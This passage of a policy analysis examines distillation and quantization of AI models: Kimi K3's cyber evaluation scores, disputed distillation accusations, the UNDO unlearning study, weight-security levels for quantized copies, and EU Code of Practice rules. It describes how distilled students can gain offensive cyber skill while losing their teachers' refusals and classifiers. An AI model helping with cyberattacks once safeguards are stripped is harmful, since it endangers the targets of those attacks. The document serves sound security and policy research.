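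Comparing the two students shows what exact traces add to visible output, but not how much of the gap with the teacher either student closed.

### Kimi K3's cyber scores

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, a much larger model that some people suspect is partly a distilled student. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with leading US models and with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity as of June. The exact ExploitBench percentages in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

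| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in a simulated attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete simulated attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the two strongest |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 scored 32.2% without completing a full exploit, which would let an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 had no successes in 41 tasks, but its true success rate on tasks like these could still be as high as about 7%.

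The simulated attack targets a small corporate network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got about halfway on average and completed the attack once. From that one success, UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation is easier than a real attack in some ways. It has no active defenders, it doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the goal.

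The evaluation is preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is broadly consistent with the institutes' findings. Kimi K3 was much more reliable on long cyber tasks than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before, but it had no verified solutions on the harder of Irregular's test sets.

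The institutes allowed up to 100 million tokens for each simulated attack, nearly 200 times the largest budget in OpenAI's study. The two studies may count tokens differently, but the gap is so large that the institutes' results are probably the better guide to long attacks.

### Do the scores say anything about distillation?

The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 by training it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. The accusation is unproven. Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and two other organizations found that Kimi K3's reasoning on certain prompts was strikingly similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other open-weight models, one each from DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude Opus. But the researchers wrote that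 their work "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express.

Similar reasoning could have several causes. Models learn from overlapping web pages, many of which now contain text by other models, and developers may buy or borrow the same training sets. The similarity is less likely to be a general resemblance among all reasoning models, because two models lack it, but that doesn't show how Kimi K3 acquired its style.

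OpenAI says people linked to Moonshot were behind the core of one campaign to extract its models' reasoning. It first saw activity from the campaign in the first week of July 2026, according to *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Unless the activity began before OpenAI noticed it, there was too little time for it to have shaped much of such a large model's training.

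If Kimi K3 did learn from Claude, distillation might explain its uneven abilities. The Decoder suggests that the model's training text could have covered general knowledge, programming and agent tasks but little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's safeguards block such requests. The institutes tested the US models with the equivalent safeguards switched off, so they may have measured skills that no outside developer could have copied through a public service.

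This explanation fits the scores, but so do others. Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 less on security tasks than its US competitors trained their models. GLM-5.2 did worse than Kimi K3 on both tests, and Chinese models have consistently trailed US ones in CAISI's cybersecurity measurements since early 2025. Moonshot's models also had this weakness before the accusation. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics. The later Kimi K3.1 Pro still showed the weakness in a single security task described in Hacktron's *php2shell*, where it never completed the first step while two US models finished the whole task.

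OpenAI's results also complicate The Decoder's explanation. OpenAI's students learned only from programming and defensive work, yet after reinforcement learning they scored 26.2% and 36.0% on ExploitBench, on either side of Kimi K3's 32.2%. The scores come from different set-ups, so the closeness may be a coincidence. Still, they suggest that a score like Kimi K3's is compatible with learning from a teacher that never demonstrated an attack. Kimi K3's score is equally compatible with no distillation, since the evaluation includes no version of the model trained without the disputed data.

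Even full access to Moonshot's training data might not give a yes-or-no answer, because many developers use some text from other companies' models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation as standard practice in the industry and says that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models. It is more useful to ask how much a particular set of outputs added to a particular skill. A controlled comparison like OpenAI's can measure this, unlike a score for a finished model.

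### When the teacher no longer shows a capability

If a teacher has been made to forget something, a student that starts with random weights doesn't learn it from that teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with small language models in which Korean stood in for hazardous knowledge.

They trained a bilingual model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. The English-only model then served as the teacher for two students:

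- **The bilingual model**, which already knew Korean.
- **A new network** with random weights, which knew nothing.

Both students learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on English and Korean text. By the end, each behaved almost exactly like a model that had never seen Korean. Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, using several learning rates and judging each model by its fastest recovery. The bilingual student regained its Korean quickly, while the new network learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher. A similar experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

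Training had suppressed the bilingual student's Korean without removing the knowledge from its weights. A new network learns only from the teacher's outputs, which contained no Korean.

Developers rarely have a teacher that never saw the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary unlearning. They made the bilingual model forget Korean, then used it to teach a new network of the same size. The student learned Korean much more slowly than the teacher relearned it, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without Korean.

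The quality of the unlearning still affected how easily the student could be retrained in the unwanted skills. In the arithmetic experiment, a teacher treated with the best method answered 80% of addition and subtraction problems correctly, but only 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. With RMU, another unlearning method, the figures were 62% and 6.8%. The RMU teacher's student was easier to retrain in multiplication and division than the best method's student, though still harder than the RMU teacher itself.

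Unlike a quantized copy, in which rounding can bring forgotten text back, a new student inherits none of the original's weights.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *α* × *β* × random noise

Setting *α* = 0 leaves the copy unchanged, and *α* = *β* = 1 turns it into a new random network. The unlearned model then teaches its damaged copy until the copy regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted material or has gone once through the pretraining text. More damage makes the unwanted skill harder to relearn, but the repair takes more compute. An *α* of 0.2 made Korean noticeably harder to relearn, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting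 model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% as much compute.

Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, using Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They shrank every weight by a quarter, so that 0.40 became 0.30, and added no noise. Across seven ways of retraining the model, UNDO made the hazardous knowledge harder to recover than unlearning alone did. It also lowered MMLU performance by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar balance between safety and general ability. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

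The strongest results therefore come from small networks with random starting weights, but most reasoning students, including the R1-Distill models, start from a pretrained network. The bilingual model is the closer comparison for these students. A pretrained student can perfectly imitate a teacher that lacks hazardous knowledge and still keep whatever it learned in its own pretraining.

A student of Lee and colleagues' unlearned teachers didn't acquire the missing skill, while OpenAI's students improved at offensive tasks that their teacher hadn't performed for them. The results differ most likely because OpenAI's teacher still had the skills that attack and defence share. Finding a flaw requires a close understanding of the code, whether the aim is to fix the flaw or exploit it. A model learns very little Korean, however, from English text. Whether a student acquires a capability that its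 teacher doesn't demonstrate thus depends on how much of that capability the teacher's other outputs reveal.

### Capability without safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum warns that distillation can reproduce a teacher's core capabilities without necessarily reproducing its safety measures. OpenAI gives the example of a student that helps with cyberattacks when its teacher would have refused.

Developers protect a model mainly by training it to refuse dangerous requests, which changes its weights, and by running separate software around it, such as classifiers that check requests and answers. A quantized copy keeps the refusal training, though rounding may weaken it. A student doesn't automatically get either protection. It can learn to refuse only if its training examples include refusals, and the usual filter for reasoning traces would remove them because it keeps only correct solutions.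 Training on the teacher's text can't reproduce the classifiers, because they are separate from the model.

A student's developer can add new safeguards, so leaving them out is a choice. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks in the government tests. Because the model's origin is disputed, this isn't evidence that distillation removed safeguards, but it does show that a developer can release a model with considerable offensive skill and few effective limits on its use.

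Missing safeguards matter even when a student is much weaker than its teacher. The strongest US models completed the simulated attack six or seven times in ten with their system-level safeguards off, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts with the protections Moonshot gave it. Comparing what an attacker could do with two models requires testing each in the form available to its users.

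### Biology and chemistry

OpenAI names biology as a concern because a model that assists with biological research could also help someone develop a dangerous pathogen. But its transfer study measured only cyber capability, as did the government evaluation of Kimi K3. Lee and colleagues measured biology, but they tested whether forgotten knowledge stays forgotten, not whether a student acquires a capable teacher's knowledge. None of these studies covers chemistry.

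The cyber results may not carry over to laboratory work. Reinforcement learning supplied much of the skill of OpenAI's students, and success at writing exploits is easy to reward because software can check whether an exploit works. There is no such quick and cheap check for a laboratory procedure. A developer could still reward correct answers to written questions about laboratory work, but answering them is only part of being able to help with it.

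Biology and chemistry also depend more on specific facts. Distilled students usually fall further behind their teachers in factual recall than in mathematics, and a student can't learn a rare fact that never appears in its training text. If a teacher refuses dangerous questions, few of the most hazardous facts will appear in that text.

However, a pretrained student may not need the teacher for the facts, since even Qwen3-8B does well on WMDP's biology questions. A stronger teacher might instead improve its ability to apply those facts, such as in planning an experiment or working out why one failed. The student could learn this from legitimate scientific work. That would resemble the transfer from defensive to offensive security in OpenAI's study, but nobody appears to have published a test of it.

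A useful experiment would follow OpenAI's design. Researchers would score a pretrained student on hazardous biology and chemistry, then train some copies of it on a teacher's ordinary scientific answers alone and others on those answers with the teacher's exact reasoning. They would then score the copies and the teacher on the same tests. WMDP alone wouldn't be enough. The most informative tests would use long, open-ended problems, and their designers would have good reason not to publish the questions or detailed answers.

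## What do these losses mean for how well each copy should be protected?

A 4-bit copy of a large model needs the same protection as its original, because it can do nearly everything the original can and is easier to move. A distilled student needs as much protection as its own abilities warrant, which is often much less than its teacher needs. Both conclusions apply only to models whose developers keep the weights private. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how developers could prevent model theft, points out that securing particular copies has no value once a model is publicly available.

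The argument for the 4-bit copy has four steps:

1. Developers protect weights because of what someone else could do with them. Training a leading model takes enormous resources, but RAND notes that running one is cheap, and nobody could monitor or restrict a thief's use of it.
2. With 4-bit weights, models usually keep 94–99% of their score on difficult reasoning tests, and probably most of their hazardous knowledge. A thief could do nearly as much with the copy as with the original.
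3. The 4-bit file is about a quarter of the size, so it takes less time to move and runs on fewer processors.
4. If a developer guards the copy less well, nearly all of the original's capability is only as safe as the copy.

RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among 38 ways attackers could get closer to a model's weights. This warning applies to quantized copies because developers make them to run models cheaply, and so may store them on many more machines than the original.

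### File size and transfer time

At a fixed rate, the time needed to move a file is proportional to its bits per parameter:

transfer time = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bits sent per second

The table applies this to a model with one trillion parameters at 100 million bits per second. The quantized files with fewer than 8 bits per weight have one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights.

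| Bits per parameter | File size | Transfer time | Capability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.00 TB | 44 hours | Reference |
| 8 | 1.00 TB | 22 hours | No measurable loss |
| 4.125 | 0.52 TB | 11 hours | Usually 94–99% on hard reasoning tests |
| 3.125 | 0.39 TB | 9 hours | 66–96%, usually least in small models |
| 2.125 | 0.27 TB | 6 hours | 59% in a 4-billion-parameter model, after further training |

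RAND assumes that leading models take up terabytes and will keep growing, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. Quantization weakens this assumption, but half a terabyte is still a lot of data. A developer who limits how fast data can leave its systems should base the limit on the smallest copy that keeps the dangerous capability. For the 4-bit copy to take as long to move as the 16-bit one, the limit has to be 3.9 times lower.

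Brown and colleagues' files, which need repair before use, could be even smaller, but full test results for the method exist only for models with up to 7 billion parameters. A model released in 4 bits, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, starts at the 4-bit size.

A distilled student's size does almost nothing to protect it from theft. At the same rate, a 4-bit copy of a student with 32 billion parameters takes 22 minutes to transfer.

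### Losses that benchmarks miss

An average retention of 98% could overstate how dangerous a quantized copy is. The losses fall mostly on long reasoning, code and tasks with many steps. Cyberattacks and laboratory projects require these, so a copy might have lost the ability that made its original worth guarding.

A copy's loss of capability would justify weaker protection only if the developer had measured the loss that remained on dangerous tasks after trying to repair it. In NVIDIA's tests of 4-bit copies, further training recovered most of the loss on hard mathematics, and someone who stole a copy could attempt the same repair.

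Repeated attempts can also make up for a loss when it is easy to check whether an attempt has worked. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the number needed for a 90% chance of at least one success is

attempts = log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − *p*)

rounded up. Suppose the original succeeds 30% of the time and the copy only 20%. The copy has lost a third of its score, but it needs 11 attempts where the original needs 7. This helps less if a failed attempt alerts the target or ruins expensive materials.

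Protecting a harmless copy too heavily is inconvenient, but protecting a dangerous one too lightly is worse because a leak can't be undone. RAND suggests that developers could apply security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. For quantized copies, that would mean keeping the original's protection until tests show a large loss that training doesn't repair. The same default makes sense at 3 bits, because the larger reasoning models kept most of their scores there. At 2 bits, there is too little evidence about large models to treat the low bit count as a safeguard.

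### Why a student needs its own tests

Neither a student's size nor its teacher's strength reliably predicts what the student can do. R1's 32-billion-parameter student came close to R1 on one mathematics exam but scored less than half as high as R1 on following instructions in several languages. Another student learned far more from one teacher than from an equally strong one. Protecting every student as heavily as its teacher would waste effort on many weak models, but protecting them all lightly would expose the few that match their teachers at something dangerous.

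The tests should measure what the student can do rather than what it agrees to do, since it may not refuse everything its teacher refuses. They should also account for what further training could add. In OpenAI's transfer study, light reinforcement learning raised one student's score on a cybersecurity test from 1.5% to 30.6%. Anyone who based that student's protection on its first score would have badly underestimated what it could do.

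However, someone without the student could give the same training to a model that anyone can download. What matters is therefore the difference between the two after that training:

added danger = what the student could do − what the best downloadable model could do

Suppose a private distilled model scores 30% on a test of dangerous skills and the best downloadable model scores 20%. If further training raises the scores to 45% and 43%, keeping the distilled model private prevents little harm. If it raises them to 60% and 43%, protecting the distilled model matters more than one would guess from the original 10-point gap. The same comparison applies to quantized copies, but a quantized copy of a leading closed model will usually be much more capable than any downloadable model.

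### When a student is also quantized

If a student keeps 90% of its teacher's score and its 4-bit copy keeps 98% of the student's, the copy keeps 0.90 × 0.98, or 88%, of the teacher's score. With *T*, *S* and *C* for the scores of the teacher, the student and the student's quantized copy:

*C* ÷ *T* = (*S* ÷ *T*) × (*C* ÷ *S*)

This is always true when all the scores come from the same test. Forecasts based on it can be wrong, because people usually take the 98% from another model or from an average over several tests.

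R1's smallest student, for example, reached 36% of R1's score on AIME 2024. In the study by Liu, Sun and colleagues, a 4-bit copy of that student kept 97% of the student's average score over five tests. Multiplying the two figures predicts that the 4-bit copy keeps 35% of R1's score on AIME 2024. But Kurtić and colleagues found that a 4-bit copy kept only 82% of the student's score on that exam, which lowers the result to 30%.

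Small students are more likely than large ones to do worse than the forecast, because rounding tends to harm small models more. Scores on long tasks can also fall below the forecast, because losses at each step may compound. A copy could also do better than the forecast, because further training on the teacher's output could repair some of both losses at once. A developer can test the finished copy instead of relying on the forecast.

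### How long a copy stays ahead

A stolen copy loses value as public models catch up with it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months. In July 2026, UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks. If these lags hold, a thief who steals a leading model on its release day gains a lead of several months over someone who waits for an open model of similar ability.

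A gap in scores can be turned into a rough gap in time:

time behind = gap in points ÷ points gained per month

Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by 44 points on ExploitBench. If that gap represents four to seven months of progress, scores on the test rise by 6 to 11 points a month. A 4-bit copy of the leading model that lost 5% of its score, or about 4 points, would then be only 11 to 19 days behind its original. The 5% is an assumption, and scores rarely rise this steadily. Even so, the copy would have to lose several times as much before it fell to the level of the open models.

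Neither lag estimate isolates distilled copies, because each compares open-weight models with closed ones regardless of how developers trained them. Some open models may have learned much from a closed teacher and others little, and the open group excludes any student model whose weights are private. The lag also reflects differences in chips, data and research. The Center for New American Security's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper that favours strong action against unauthorized distillation, acknowledges a similar uncertainty about why Chinese models come closer to US ones in science and programming than in abstract reasoning. The cause could be distillation or simply what their developers chose to work on.

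The falling value of a copy is a reason to review its protection regularly, but a weak reason to protect it less from the start. Within several months, a thief could do serious damage with the copy or use it to train other models. The copy can still be used to attack the same targets after an open model overtakes it, but keeping it private no longer prevents many people from making such attacks. A developer could reasonably relax protection once a downloadable model matches the copy on the relevant dangerous tasks, whether that takes three months or a year.

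### What existing guidance covers

RAND's report sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker, up to the best-resourced state operations. It covers theft, copying and "mimicry" of weights, and lists distillation as a possible attack. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that it was very uncertain whether such AI-specific attacks were feasible. The report's chapter on scope doesn't mention quantization, but under its approach of matching security to a model's assessed risk, a 4-bit copy would get much the same level as its original.

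According to RAND, developers' own safety frameworks follow the same principle by matching safety requirements to a model's capabilities and risks. A developer who follows this principle still has to decide whether to test each reduced copy or assume it is as capable as the original.

The European Union's rules come closer to an answer. Working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk" and calls for measures in proportion to that risk. Its security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model the public can download. Developers must protect all other models until they publish the weights or securely delete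 them.

The exemption depends on what a model can do, regardless of how it was made, so a 4-bit copy of a leading closed model wouldn't qualify, while many small students would. But the wording leaves unclear whether a quantized copy counts as a separate model, and whether a student qualifies if it is weaker than a downloadable model overall but stronger in one dangerous area. Under the Code, signatories should interpret its rules in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. On that reading, the student's ability in the dangerous area should count for more than its average ability. A developer who deleted the 16-bit weights but kept a 4-bit copy would also defeat the purpose of secure deletion.

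The Code lets developers reuse risk assessments that are still appropriate, so an assessment of the original model might cover a quantized copy that is no more capable. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, "similarly safe or safer" models are exempt from a duty to publish summaries of certain safety documents. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, includes an entry for such models in an example framework that developers can adapt. The exemption from publishing summaries doesn't by itself justify protecting a copy less well. None of these provisions sets a separate security level for quantized or distilled copies.

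### Reported distillation campaigns

Guarding weights doesn't prevent distillation, because a student can learn from its teacher's outputs alone. US developers say this is already happening on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic made similar accusations against at least seven Chinese laboratories in September, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone.

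OpenAI's accusation against people associated with Moonshot involves much smaller numbers. The company reported 16,000 attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning on 24 and 25 July, from more than 4,000 accounts. OpenAI doesn't know whether the accounts all belonged to one actor, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and that Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation.

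These are the developers' own claims, based on account records that outsiders can't inspect. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that US security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies on 8 September. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the US allegations had no basis in fact or law. It also defended distillation as a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

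Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, but it objects to distilling models secretly and without permission. Whether a developer had permission matters for law and trade policy, but it doesn't change what the student model can do or how dangerous it would be.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much capability was transferred. DASD-4B-Thinking improved greatly in mathematics and coding after training on about 448,000 responses, so 16 million exchanges could be enough to matter. The Center for a New American Security cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 6.4 billion in the text used to fine-tune R1. But nobody outside the accused companies knows how many of the exchanges became training data.

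In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that governments should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further. The Center for a New American Security thinks the evidence is already strong enough to act on, partly because companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to invest in campaigns that didn't pay off. Their investment shows that they expected a benefit, but not how large it was. Measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model with and without the disputed data, which the Center estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Center suggests smaller controlled experiments instead, although their results might not hold for the largest models.
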